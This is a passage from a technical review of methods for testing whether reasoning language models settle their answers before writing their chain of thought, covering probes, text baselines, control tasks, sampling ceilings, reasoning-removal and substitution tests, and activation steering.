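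With balanced yes/no labels, a probe can get half the control answers right by guessing, so its selectivity can hardly exceed 50 points. A selectivity of 26 in such an experiment is therefore not comparable with the 26 that Hewitt and Liang measured with 45 possible tags.

### Untrained models and unprocessed tokens

The layers of a model with random weights still carry traces of the question to the last token, even though the model has not learned to answer anything. A researcher can train a probe on the random model's hidden states at that token, using the trained model's final answers as labels. The score then shows how well the probe can predict those answers using only traces of the input and what the probe itself learns.

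A probe can learn a lot of the task itself, even when the model's weights have been reset. In the GPT-2 experiments of Li and colleagues, a multilayer perceptron tagged 47.9% of words correctly on the reset model, compared with 12.6% for the majority baseline and 94.0% for a probe on the trained model. When Voita and Titov randomised ELMo's layers but kept its trained word vectors, accuracy on the first layer above those vectors fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the description length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits.

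*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* uses this control for a small model that answers questions by following a chain of relations. The model reuses the same block of layers several times and chooses from forty possible answers. When the questions consisted of arbitrary symbols, a linear probe at the last token before the answer predicted the model's future answer with 0.102 accuracy. A probe on an untrained copy scored 0.046, and none of 1,000 label permutations gave a score above 0.064.

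By coincidence, a baseline that always relies on the most frequent answers also scored 0.046. In a version with English-like sentences, the probe scored more than double the untrained copy's 0.025 but only slightly above the frequency baseline, so researchers should report both baselines.

The paper calls its untrained copy of the model a "zero-step control" because it has had zero steps of training, though it still runs all its layers. If a probe does better on the trained model than on this copy, training made the answer easier to extract. This may be because a trained model represents words and topics better, rather than because it computes the answer early.

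A true zero-computation control uses the token vectors before the first layer. In most current models, these depend only on the token. If every prompt ends with the same colon, the vector at that position is identical for all questions, and a probe on it must score at chance. A higher score would mean a mistake in the code. This control is much more informative for probes that read the whole question.

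### Probes that read the whole text

An attention-pooling probe combines the activations of all tokens up to a given point. In its simplest form, it learns a vector $\mathbf q$ that determines how much each token counts and a vector $\mathbf v$ that determines what it contributes. For token states $\mathbf h_1,\dots,\mathbf h_T$, its score is

$$s=\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\,\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf h_t,\qquad a_t=\frac{\exp(\mathbf q\cdot\mathbf h_t)}{\sum_{u=1}^{T}\exp(\mathbf q\cdot\mathbf h_u)}.$$

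Boppana and colleagues trained probes of this type on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B to predict which of four letters the model would finally choose. They trained one probe per layer and cut the texts off at random points, so that each probe would work on texts of any length. On 528 held-out MMLU questions, the best layer for DeepSeek-R1 gave these results:

| Probe | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention pooling over the text so far | 88.0% |
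| Linear probe on a single token | 31.9% |
| Attention pooling, trained on random labels | 28.2% |

These figures are averages over all positions in the text, including late ones where the reasoning may have practically stated the answer, so the 88.0% does not measure performance before the reasoning begins. The linear probe's 31.9% also does not show that the last prompt token lacks the answer. That probe had to work at every position, whereas Cox and colleagues trained theirs for a single position. A linear probe trained only on DeepSeek-R1's last prompt token might do much better.

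Boppana and colleagues interpret the low score with random labels as evidence that their probe does not learn the task on its own. But if they drew a separate label for each question, any probe would have scored close to chance. A better test would be a control task that assigns the same random label to all questions that share a feature.

For both models, the attention probes predicted the answer better than chance before the end of the question. The model may be working out the answer as it reads, or the probe may be acting as a text classifier. Before the first layer, $\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf h_t$ is a fixed weight for each word, so the probe is a bag-of-words classifier that also learns how much attention to give each word. In later layers, the token states also reflect the context, and the probe can combine information from tokens across the question that the model itself may never combine.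 A probe on the last prompt token can use only the information that the model has moved to that token.

An attention probe therefore needs text baselines that use the same kind of probe. The researcher can train one on the model's token vectors before the first layer, and another on a different model's activations for the same text. For both, she should cut the text off at the same points as for the original probe.

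The results by layer already provide part of this comparison. For DeepSeek-R1, probes succeeded only from about layer 20, even though probes on earlier layers had access to the same words. This suggests that single-word cues do not explain the result. For GPT-OSS, probes on some of the first few layers also worked to a degree, so wording is a more plausible explanation there. In both cases, the probes could still be using clues that any comparable model would extract from the question.

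Aligning the scores with the parts of the prompt would also help. Boppana and colleagues plot accuracy by relative position in the whole text, so the same position on the plot can fall before the options in one prompt and after them in another. Before the options appear, the question cannot determine which letter is correct. Above-chance accuracy there would suggest that the model remembers the benchmark or that the correct letters follow some pattern.

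### When a probe finds nothing

Han and colleagues created DecisionDepth, a set of puzzles that each have several candidate answers. The puzzles involve chains of rules, conditional code names or ranges of values. Every candidate appears once in the description, in the same role and at a random place, so no surface feature reveals the answer. Qwen3.5-4B solves nearly all of the puzzles when it reasons. A small probe applied at the end of the prompt picked the final answer 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% expected by chance.

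The probe might have been too simple, so Han and colleagues tried four others on activations from before the model reasoned, averaged over the lines of the puzzle. The simplest had one weight per dimension, and the largest was a multilayer perceptron with 6.3 million parameters. Accuracy on the training puzzles rose with probe size from 0.300 to 0.959. On held-out puzzles, it stayed between 0.157 and 0.193 for every probe and at every stage of training. Chance was 0.176, and the researchers had decided in advance to count only a score of at least 0.226 as a hidden signal. The larger probes memorised more but learned nothing that applied to new puzzles. They also failed to solve the task themselves, although they might with far more training data.

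#### Planted signals

A probe may also fail because it cannot detect the kind of signal the model uses. To test this, Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's vector to each state and retrained the probe. They tried the vector at full strength, at one tenth and at about one thirtieth:

| Planted signal | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.221 | 0.240 |
| 0.03 | 0.249 | 0.217 |
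| 0.1 | 0.317 | 0.289 |
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.867 |

The chance levels were 0.186 for Qwen and 0.192 for Llama. At one tenth of full strength, the planted signal clearly raised both scores. At one thirtieth, Llama's score was lower than with no planted signal, so the probe could not distinguish a signal that weak from noise. On Logical Deduction, even the one-tenth signal had no visible effect (0.177 against a chance level of 0.173), so a low score there would be little evidence that a signal is absent. All these tests used states from partway through the reasoning, just before the model named a wrong candidate. Interpreting a null result from before the reasoning requires planting the signal in states from that earlier point.

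Han and colleagues did so for MMLU. They first planted the vector of the correct option's text, but the probe could not recover it reliably because the options were too similar in meaning, so they recorded the attempt as uninformative. They then planted a distinct code for each of the four option positions, and the probe recovered it 100% of the time at full strength and 88.2% of the time at one-tenth strength.

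Han and colleagues looked at the score on the unmodified states only after this check, and it was just below the majority baseline. Given this check, the probe would probably have found a position code of that kind if there had been one, but the model could represent its answer in another direction or in a way that a simple probe cannot read. Han and colleagues therefore report only that they did not detect a signal. They also see no contradiction with Boppana and colleagues' results, because the models, layers, prompts and probes were different.

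A signal the model produces itself is a more realistic check than a planted one. *Why2Speak* provides such a signal with its direct classifier, which decides without reasoning.

#### Probes that fail to train

Training problems can also push a probe's score down to chance. When Boppana and colleagues tuned their attention probe for DeepSeek-R1, a learning rate of 0.001 gave an average accuracy of 88.0%, while a rate of 0.00001 gave 25.5% with everything else unchanged. A researcher who had tried only the lower rate might have concluded that the activations contained no information about the answer. For a smaller 14-billion-parameter model, the probes for a few layers worked well but most failed, and Boppana and colleagues suspect that the training was unstable.

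Han and colleagues had similar trouble when they trained attention probes on DecisionDepth to predict which candidate the model would mention next. With Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 probes reduced their training loss. With Qwen3-8B, the final losses were between 1.80 and 1.91, which is worse than the loss of about 1.79 from uniform guessing on the same type of puzzle. They did not calculate accuracy for these probes. They argue that a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is absent.

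Their three checks are easy to copy: the training loss must end lower than it started, the gradients that adjust the probe must not vanish, and the largest attention weight must average less than 0.9, so that the probe does not rely almost entirely on one token. Passing these checks shows only that the probe has learned something about its training data. The largest probe in the DecisionDepth experiment fitted 95.9% of its training puzzles, so a failure to train cannot explain why it failed on new ones.

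## Testing whether the answer was settled or only predictable

Suppose a language model is asked whether 417 + 268 + 903 + 551 is even. In every run, it adds the numbers one by one, reaches 2,139 and answers "no". A probe that predicts the "no" before the reasoning starts may have detected an early decision, or only clues to an answer that the model still had to work out. Even if the probe beats every text baseline and passes every control task, either explanation could still be true. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where the two explanations predict different results.

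### How predictable the answer is

Since all runs of a prompt share one pre-reasoning state, a probe can do no better than guess each question's most common answer. If $p(a\mid q)$ is the share of runs on question $q$ that end in answer $a$, the ceiling on its expected accuracy is:

$$\text{Accuracy}\le\mathbb E_q\left[\max_a p(a\mid q)\right]$$

If a model always gives the same answer on 60% of questions and splits its answers 60 to 40 on the rest, a probe's accuracy can be at most 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84%. If half the questions in each group lean towards "yes", the highest possible AUROC is 0.94. Both limits are the same whether the model decides before it writes or works out every answer in its reasoning, so even a probe that reaches 84% doesn't show when the model settled on its answer.

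The ceiling limits how often the model can be committed to its final answer before it reasons. An early answer depends only on the pre-reasoning state, so it is the same in every run and can match at most 84% of the final answers. In the remaining runs, the final answer depended on what the model wrote or on the random sampling of the answer.

To estimate the ceiling, a researcher has to run each question many times. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 runs from each starting point, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and counts outputs without a readable answer as a separate category. With few runs, the estimate is too high. If the model is really split 50/50 on a question, the more common answer has an average share of 60% in 16 runs and 69% in 5 runs. Picking the most common answer from half of the runs and scoring it on the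 other half instead gives an estimate that is slightly too low.

A model's published accuracy is a lower bound on the ceiling, because its most common answer to a question is at least as frequent as the gold answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the DecisionDepth puzzles, so the ceiling there is at least 98.7%. Yet Han and colleagues' probe at the end of the prompt did no better than chance. A simple probe may therefore fail to predict an answer even when reliable reasoning makes it predictable in principle.

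The runs have to involve sampling. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a researcher cuts off a greedily decoded text and lets the model continue greedily, the model reproduces the rest of the text. The answer is then the same wherever the text is cut, which shows only that the procedure is deterministic.

Even with sampling, a stable answer can be mistaken for an early decision. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues estimate the answer probabilities at many points in a reasoning text, including the point before its first word. They count the model as committed from the first point after which one answer's probability stays at or above 80% until the end. But these probabilities average over all the reasoning still to come, so a model that always solves the addition problem correctly would count as committed before it had added anything. In their data, commitment came earlier than average for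 the combinations of model and task with the highest accuracy, which reliable reasoning alone could explain.

Their method is more informative when the probabilities change. They call a run a "rescue" if the gold answer is not the most common answer before the reasoning but is by the end. If the change is larger than chance would produce with 16 samples, the text of that run has moved the model away from its usual answer.

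Comparing two runs of the same question controls for everything the question determines. A pre-reasoning probe must score exactly 0.5, or chance, because both runs start from the same state. Kirin found that activations from early in the reasoning still helped distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. That part of the signal must have arisen after the prompt.

### What the probe predicts when the model is wrong

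When Qwen3-8B got a question wrong, Han and colleagues' probe usually predicted the model's own answer and rarely the gold one. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency without a probe. They asked Qwen3-4B which of two sums was larger, and it was right 84.4% of the time. In eight runs, the model's preference settled on a wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before that answer appeared, compared with 31 tokens across all runs that met their definition of a settled preference.

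Both results show that the signal predicts the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. They do not show that the answer was settled early, because mistakes can be as predictable as correct answers. A model that regularly fails to carry a digit will get the same sums wrong each time, and a probe could learn which sums require carrying. A text classifier trained on the model's final answers should therefore be tested on the same wrongly answered questions. Both experiments also probed the model during its reasoning, when the text already contained some of the work.

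The test is easy to repeat before the model reasons, but it needs enough questions that the model gets wrong. A model with 88% accuracy gets 60 of 500 test questions wrong. If these are yes/no questions, the probe has to predict the model's answer on about 63% of those 60 to do significantly better than a coin toss.

### When direct and final answers differ

A direct answer shows what the model would say if it had to answer without reasoning. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) compared direct answers with answers after full reasoning for five models from the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families. On GPQA-Diamond, the models' accuracy ranged from 30.8% to 42.3% without reasoning and from 49.0% to 73.1% with it. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, the ranges were 40.4–50.4% without reasoning and 61.1–79.4%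 with it.

Reasoning also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, so the gain in accuracy understates how many answers changed. Taking both directions into account, each model must have changed its answer on at least a fifth of the questions. These are the questions on which to test a probe that was trained on final answers:

- If the probe predicts the direct answer, it has found a first guess that the reasoning went on to overrule.
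- If it predicts the final answer, the state contains information about where the reasoning will lead, although the model did not use it when it had to answer at once. This fits a state that holds the ingredients of an answer better than one that holds a finished answer.

The second result could also arise if asking for a direct answer disturbs the model. Telling the model in the prompt not to reason changes its pre-reasoning state. Appending the start of an answer to the unchanged prompt is better, because the direct answer then comes from the same state that the probe reads.

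Cox and colleagues have suitable data for this test. On Logical Deduction, Gemma 2 9B was right 65.4% of the time without reasoning and 89.6% of the time with it. Since each question has only two possible answers, these accuracies mean that the model's direct and final answers differ on between 121 and 225 of the 500 test questions.

No one has run the test yet, but a rough calculation suggests that the probe's AUROC of 0.878 on this task could come from detecting a first guess that the reasoning corrects in a fifth of cases. Suppose the model leans towards "yes" or "no" before it reasons, and the strength of this leaning follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both final answers. If the leaning matches the final answer on 76% of questions, the most that the two accuracies allow, its AUROC is 0.84. If it matches on 80%, the AUROC is 0.88. The 80% figure corresponds to another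 of the researchers' tests, in which Gemma 2 9B changed 10 of 50 correct answers when they removed its reasoning.

Jo gives a small example of an early leaning that did not last. Across 200 sampled runs of the car-wash question, Qwen3-8B recommended walking 184 times and driving 10 times. In 6 of the runs that ended with "drive", Jo could apply the activation reader just before the model's recommendation, and in 5 of them the reader's output was "walk". The model had reasoned at length before nine of the ten "drive" answers. Jo suggests that "walk" is the model's default and that reasoning occasionally overrides it. Six runs of a single question cannot establish that, but they show that a model may still give a different answer from the one read early from its activations.

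### Whether decodability falls when reasoning helps

If a task requires reasoning, the answer should be harder to decode beforehand. The results of Cox and colleagues partly fit this. Averaged over their five models, the figures are:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
| Social Chemistry | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
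| Sports Understanding | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 |
| Logical Deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 |

The probe is almost perfect on the two tasks where reasoning barely changes accuracy, and weaker on the other two. Cox and colleagues conclude that on Logical Deduction, the models compute the answer during the reasoning. But reasoning helps about equally on Sports Understanding and Logical Deduction, by 9 to 10 points, while the probe's scores on those two tasks are far apart. With only four tasks, other differences between the tasks could easily produce this pattern.

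Within Logical Deduction, the relationship is even reversed. Gemma 2 9B gained the most accuracy from reasoning (24 points) and also had the highest AUROC (0.878). Gemma 2 2B had the lowest AUROC (0.688), and reasoning barely changed its accuracy (62.4% without it and 62.2% with it).

The sampling ceiling may explain this reversal. A model that is right 89.6% of the time must give fairly consistent answers, so a probe could score high even if the model settles most of its answers while reasoning. The smaller model's reasoning may lead to different answers in different runs, which would lower its ceiling. Repeated runs would test this. Either way, comparisons between tasks or models should report each probe's score next to its own ceiling.

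### Removing or replacing the reasoning

Cox and colleagues also changed the reasoning text and checked whether the answer changed with it. For each of the 20 combinations of model and task, they took 50 runs with a correct answer. In the removal test, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis followed by "So the best answer is:". In the substitution test, GPT-5 edited the model's own reasoning as lightly as possible, so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The ranges across the five models were:

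| Task | Answers changed after removal | Answers changed after substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social Chemistry | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports Understanding | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical Deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |

After removal, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations. Cox and colleagues take this as evidence that the final answer usually doesn't depend on the reasoning text. The test shows that the models can usually reach the same answer without the text, but not that they reach it that way when they write the text. Someone who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 can still work it out by adding 8 seven times, and her answer would be the same if we took away her notes. Because the researchers chose only runs with correct answers, they probably also selected easier questions, on which the answer given without reasoning is more likely to match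 the one given with it.

The ellipsis that replaces the removed reasoning can itself affect the answer. After removal, Gemma 2 9B was right on only 48% of the Sports Understanding questions it had just answered correctly. When prompted for a direct answer, it was right on 77.8% of all the questions. Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 32% of its answers on this task after removal, but only 16% when wrong reasoning was substituted. If removal had changed the answers only because the models needed their reasoning, substitution should have changed at least as many.

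The format can also make a model look less dependent on its reasoning. Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on Logical Deduction was 83.2% with reasoning and 72.4% without, so removing the reasoning should have made at least 13% of its correct answers wrong. In the removal test, none of the 50 answers changed, which is compatible with a true rate of at most about 7%. Cox and colleagues note that the four worked examples in this test's prompt still included their reasoning, which probably made the task easier than it was with the direct-answer prompt.

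The substitution test addresses commitment more directly, since a committed model would give the same answer whatever steps the text contained. On Anachronisms, where the probe's AUROC was at least 0.988 for every model, more than half of the answers followed the altered reasoning. The researchers conclude that the models form an answer early but that later reasoning can still change it. Under the stricter definition of commitment, in which the early answer determines the final one, the models were not committed to most of these answers.

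A high rate of change also doesn't prove that the reasoning normally produces the answer. In ordinary runs, the model's early leaning and its written reasoning may agree, and either might be enough on its own to produce the answer. A low rate is ambiguous too, because the model may notice the error and correct it while reasoning.

Some answers may change simply because the inserted text is unusual. Ballon and colleagues measured such side effects by giving models three kinds of replacement text, each as long as the original reasoning. The changes in accuracy, compared with no reasoning at all, were:

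| Text inserted before the answer | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own full reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Reasoning about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

Reasoning about the wrong question can reduce accuracy considerably without arguing for a wrong answer to the right one. The substitution test by Cox and colleagues therefore needs a similar control, such as asking GPT-5 for equally small edits that leave the conclusion unchanged. If 15% of answers changed after those edits and 70% after the misleading ones, the misleading content would account for about 55 percentage points. The control would also capture changes caused only by resampling the answer.

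### When the text states the answer

Tests that corrupt reasoning can mislead if the text ends by stating the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 3B complete solutions to GSM8K problems and altered the last third of each, for example by adding one to the numbers. This also changed the line at the end that states the answer, such as "The answer is 24". Accuracy fell from 97% to 21%. When Garcia removed only the answer line, altering the last third reduced accuracy by 4 points instead of 76, which suggests that most of the original drop came from the changed answer line and not from the corrupted steps.

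In another experiment, Garcia varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, using 300 problems for each combination. Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy was:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct reasoning** | 100% | 40% |
| **Wrong reasoning** | 95% | 2% |

The model mostly copied the answer line. Qwen3-8B behaved similarly, but the largest models copied it less. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5 7B was never right in 200 attempts, while Qwen 2.5 32B was right 94% of the time.

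An explicit wrong answer can make a model look easily swayed by its reasoning when it has only copied the last line. In a test of commitment, an early decision has the opposite effect. Cox and colleagues reduced the risk of copying by telling GPT-5 to leave out the answer and remove earlier comments such as "This is implausible because ...". Their high rates of change on Anachronisms are therefore less likely to come from copying, although manually checking the edited texts would be a sensible precaution.

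Removing the answer line can cause its own problems. Garcia first replaced it with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." With this replacement, Qwen 2.5 7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of its 100 answers. A more neutral sentence removed most of this effect, but accuracy was still only 27%, compared with 61% for the original solutions. An ellipsis also needs to be checked for such effects.

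Garcia also recommends measuring how often the model is right with no reasoning text. If it does just as well without the text, its resistance to errors in the text shows nothing about which steps matter. A model may also treat a finished text differently from one it is writing. Garcia found that fewer than 5% of answers were settled early when the models wrote their own reasoning, even though the same kind of model readily copied an answer from a finished text.

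### The words about to be written

A model's activations must contain what it needs to produce its next words. If those words include a possible answer, a probe can detect the upcoming words and appear to have found a decision. Han and colleagues designed a test for this. They took the activations at the token just before the reasoning first mentions a wrong candidate, using only cases where the correct one had not yet appeared. They then trained the same type of probe on two labels, the candidate that the model mentions next and its final answer. On DecisionDepth, the accuracies were:

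| Model | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The probe could almost always tell which name was coming next, but it could hardly predict the final answer. A researcher who trained a probe only on the final answer, at positions where the model was about to write it, could easily have interpreted the signal for the next name as a decision. Such a signal can appear quickly. In Qwen, the probe identified the answer 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the model named it in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before.

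The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 467 MMLU questions, using an attention probe that read the whole text so far. At positions where the next option letter differed from the final answer, the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points and the next-mention probe by 23. The final-answer probe also beat its baseline by 40 points before the text had mentioned any option letter, which upcoming words cannot easily explain.

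The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the final answer stays the same throughout a run while the next mention keeps changing. The model, task, probe and positions also differed from those in the DecisionDepth experiment. Han and colleagues do not know what caused the reversal, because they could not vary the model and the task separately after their attention probes failed to train on DecisionDepth.

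The words that follow the last prompt token are the start of the reasoning text, and they matter if the model begins with a verdict, such as "This is implausible because ...". The sample outputs that Cox and colleagues print suggest that tasks differ in this respect, though these outputs come from runs with altered activations and may not be typical. A Social Chemistry output describes telling on people as "a commendable action" in its first sentence, while most of the Logical Deduction outputs begin by restating the clues. How soon the verdict appears could explain part of the gap between the probe's scores on the two tasks.

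A researcher can check this by recording the number of tokens before the first verdict in each run and scoring the probe separately on early and late verdicts. Questions with early verdicts are probably easier, so she should also compare early and late verdicts on questions with similar direct accuracy. She can also make the model begin with a neutral sentence, such as "Here are the facts." This replaces the model's usual opening but leaves the pre-reasoning state that the probe reads unchanged. If the probe predicts the new final answers equally well, it must detect more than the first few words the model would have written.

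When a model states its answer first, the text that follows is openly a justification. The model may well have committed to its answer, but readers can see that the answer appears before the reasons.

### General concepts such as "implausible"

Cox and colleagues applied the models' output step to the probe's direction to support their view that the probe detects a general concept. They report that the top words tend to be concepts, such as "impossible" for Anachronisms. But the lists are noisy, and one for Gemma 2 2B on Anachronisms contained "severe", "heavy" and "fortawesome".

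Cox and colleagues argue that a concept such as the oddness of a sentence counts as a "pre-committed answer" if an observer could infer the answer from it. But the model may not have inferred the answer yet, and may only use the oddness as evidence when it reasons.

One test is to ask an unrelated question about the sentences in Sports Understanding, such as whether they contain more than five words. If the probe's direction still separates plausible from implausible sentences, the model encodes a sentence's oddness even when it isn't asked about plausibility. If the separation disappears, the signal depends on the question, as it would if the probe were detecting an early answer.

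A harder task would require more than detecting the concept. Suppose the model reads two sentences and has to say whether exactly one of them is plausible. The answer is "no" if both are plausible or if neither is, so the total amount of oddness does not determine it, and a linear probe cannot compute it from a separate signal for each sentence. If a linear probe still predicted the final answer before the reasoning, and text baselines could not, the model's layers would probably have compared the two sentences already. That would be much better evidence that the model had computed the answer than an AUROC of 0.999 on Anachronisms.

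## Changing the state to test whether the early answer matters

A model has committed to its early answer if a different early answer would have caused a different final answer. A probe score cannot establish this, because a probe only reads the activations. Researchers therefore test for commitment by editing the activations and checking whether the final answer changes.

### Steering, ablation and swapping

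Steering adds a vector to the activations. Cox and colleagues reuse their probe's direction $\mathbf w$, the average "yes" state minus the average "no" state. At token $t$ and a chosen layer, the edited state is

$$\tilde{\mathbf x}_t=\mathbf x_t+\alpha\,\mathbf w,$$

where a positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". Since $\mathbf w$ is the difference between two averages, α = 1 moves the average "no" state by exactly the distance to the average "yes" state. Suppose that along this direction, "no" states average 8 and "yes" states average 12. Steering a typical "no" state with α = 1 takes it to 12, but α = 8 takes it to 40, which may be far beyond anything a real question produces. Cox and colleagues used strengths from 2 to 20.

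Ablation removes the differences between questions along one direction. With $\hat{\mathbf w}$ for the same direction scaled to length 1 and $m$ for the average position along it, the edited state is

$$\tilde{\mathbf x}_t=\mathbf x_t-\left(\mathbf x_t\cdot\hat{\mathbf w}-m\right)\hat{\mathbf w}.$$

In the example, every state would end up at 10 if the two answers were equally common. Setting the position to 0 would put every state well below the typical "no", which would amount to steering. If the model relies on this direction, ablation should make its answers depend less on the question. If the answers stay the same, the model may not use the direction, or it may carry the same information elsewhere.

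Swapping, also called activation patching, replaces a whole state with one that the model computed for a different input. A researcher could run the model on a question it answers with "yes" and insert the colon's state from a question it answers with "no". This needs no probe, and the inserted state is one the model produces itself. But that state also carries information about the other question's topic and wording, which could change the answer on its own.

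### What to compare an edit with

Some answers change even without an edit because the model samples its text, and a run with α = 0 measures how many. For steering, the usual next comparison is a random vector of the same length, perpendicular to the probe's direction, which measures how many answers change after a push of that size in an arbitrary direction. This control is fairly weak because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random vector mostly misses the ones that matter. A difference of means from an unrelated task is a stronger control.

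Neither control covers the wording of the question. In *Why2Speak*, probes applied before the reasoning did only modestly better than a text classifier, so a direction learned from such states could mostly follow the text. To test this, a researcher can learn a direction from surface features alone. She groups the training questions by the text classifier's guess $T$ and the model's final answer $A$, and averages the states in each group:

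$$\mathbf w_{\text{text}}=\tfrac12\sum_{c\in\{\text{yes},\text{no}\}}\left(\boldsymbol\mu_{T=\text{yes},\,A=c}-\boldsymbol\mu_{T=\text{no},\,A=c}\right)$$

Each difference compares questions with the same final answer, so the direction reflects the wording and not the answer. She then scales this direction to the length of $\mathbf w$ and steers with it. If it flips as many answers as $\mathbf w$ does, the steering result is not evidence that $\mathbf w$ represents an early answer. The method needs enough questions on which the text classifier is wrong. With 500 questions, a classifier that is right on 80% of them is wrong on 100, but one that is right on 97% is wrong on only 15.

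Swaps need different controls. In an identity swap, the researcher replaces a state with itself, which should change nothing unless the code has an error. In a second control, she inserts states from other questions with the same final answer. If states from "no" questions flip 40% of "yes" answers and states from other "yes" questions flip 35%, the difference in answers accounts for only about 5 of the 40 points.

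Strong edits can also garble the output. If only 20 of 50 steered answers are readable and 16 of those have flipped, the flip rate over all 50 could be from 32% to 92%. Every flip rate should therefore appear next to the share of unreadable outputs at the same edit strength.

### The steering experiment of Cox and colleagues

Cox and colleagues steered only questions that the model had answered correctly, pushing "yes" answers towards "no" and "no" answers towards "yes". They steered at the layer where the probe had scored best. For the comparison, they took 50 random test questions and drew a new perpendicular vector of the same length for each. They left out any steering strength with fewer than 20 readable answers, and most series ended early because the outputs became unreadable.

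In the five instruction-tuned models, the probe's direction flipped more answers than random vectors did on every task. The gap was largest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, where the random vectors had less effect and the probe's direction worked about as well as in the smaller models. As strength increased, the random vectors' flip rate generally levelled off near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The strongest evidence therefore comes from flip rates well above 50%, or from strengths at which the random vectors change almost nothing.

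The experiment shows that the direction can influence the answer. But Cox and colleagues add the vector at every token after the prompt, including those that state the final answer, so, as they acknowledge, part of the effect may come from directly biasing the choice of answer. The vector could strengthen a concept such as "plausible" while the model writes its conclusion, and later layers could then select the letter of the matching option. The vector cannot simply favour the letter A, because the order of the options is random.

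The formula also leaves out the colon, where the probe reads the pre-reasoning state, so the edit changes every later state but not that one. If the model stores an early answer at the colon and copies it to later tokens, steering may be overwriting the copies. The flips would look the same if there were no early answer and the vector only affected the text as the model wrote it.

### Correct reasoning with the wrong conclusion

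Cox and colleagues argue against the second possibility by examining what the steered models wrote. They used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to check whether the reasoning for each flipped answer contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed. In one example of what they call confabulation, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer. In cases of non-entailment, the premises are correct but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. They argue that if steering worked by changing the reasoning, the reasoning should support the new answer, so when it doesn't, the answer must come from a pathway that bypasses the text.

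One of their examples shows a gap in the argument. In the puzzle, a jeep is older than a wagon and a sports car is older than the jeep. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, steered towards "yes", correctly deduces that the sports car is older than the wagon, but then writes that the statement "a sports car is the newest" is therefore plausible. The steering vector was still active when the model wrote "plausible", so the vector may have acted on that word directly. The contradiction shows that something other than the written premises influenced the conclusion, but not that the influence was present before the reasoning.

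Small models also contradict themselves without steering. With reasoning, Qwen 2.5 1.5B gets about a third of the Logical Deduction questions wrong. If the judge also read those mistakes and the flips caused by random vectors, the comparison would show how much of the non-entailment is specific to the probe's direction.

The cases of confabulation are, if anything, easier to explain by an effect on the text. The vector may lead the model to write a false premise, from which the wrong answer then follows. Cox and colleagues use these cases for a different purpose, to show that the model can still reason coherently under steering. That holds for some flips, but many outputs were less coherent. To check the judge's consistency, they drew 200 of the classified outputs at random and classified them again:

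| Judge's label | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| False premise, conclusion doesn't follow ("hallucination") | 108 | 122 |
| False premise, conclusion follows (confabulation) | 47 | 41 |
| True premises, conclusion doesn't follow (non-entailment) | 40 | 35 |
| Sound reasoning | 5 | 2 |

The two runs agreed on 81.5% of the outputs. More than half of the outputs had false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, and this share tended to rise with steering strength. The argument from non-entailment relies on about a fifth of the sample.

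### The missing experiment

Cox and colleagues suggest restricting the vector to the reasoning, for instance by stopping it before the phrase that announces the final answer. In the sports-car example, that would be too late, because the verdict "plausible" comes earlier. A more direct test would edit only the pre-reasoning state and let the model continue normally. Comparing several places for the edit would separate the possible routes:

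| Where the researcher adds the vector | What a change in the final answer would mean |
|---|---|
| Last prompt token only | The pre-reasoning state affects the answer, through the text or around it |
| Last prompt token only, with the original reasoning text kept | The pre-reasoning state affects the answer without changing the text |
| Reasoning text up to the first verdict | The direction can affect the answer without acting on the words that state it |
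| Answer line only | The direction can bias the output directly |

The second row comes closest to testing commitment. The researcher edits the colon's state, then feeds in the reasoning that the model wrote without steering and has it generate only the answer. Suppose the edit flips 40 of 100 answers when the model writes new reasoning, but only 3 when the original reasoning is kept. The early state then affects the answer mainly by changing what the model writes. If the edit flips 38 with the original reasoning in place, the answer depends mostly on the early state and little on the written reasoning. A strength near α = 1 would keep the edited states close to natural ones.

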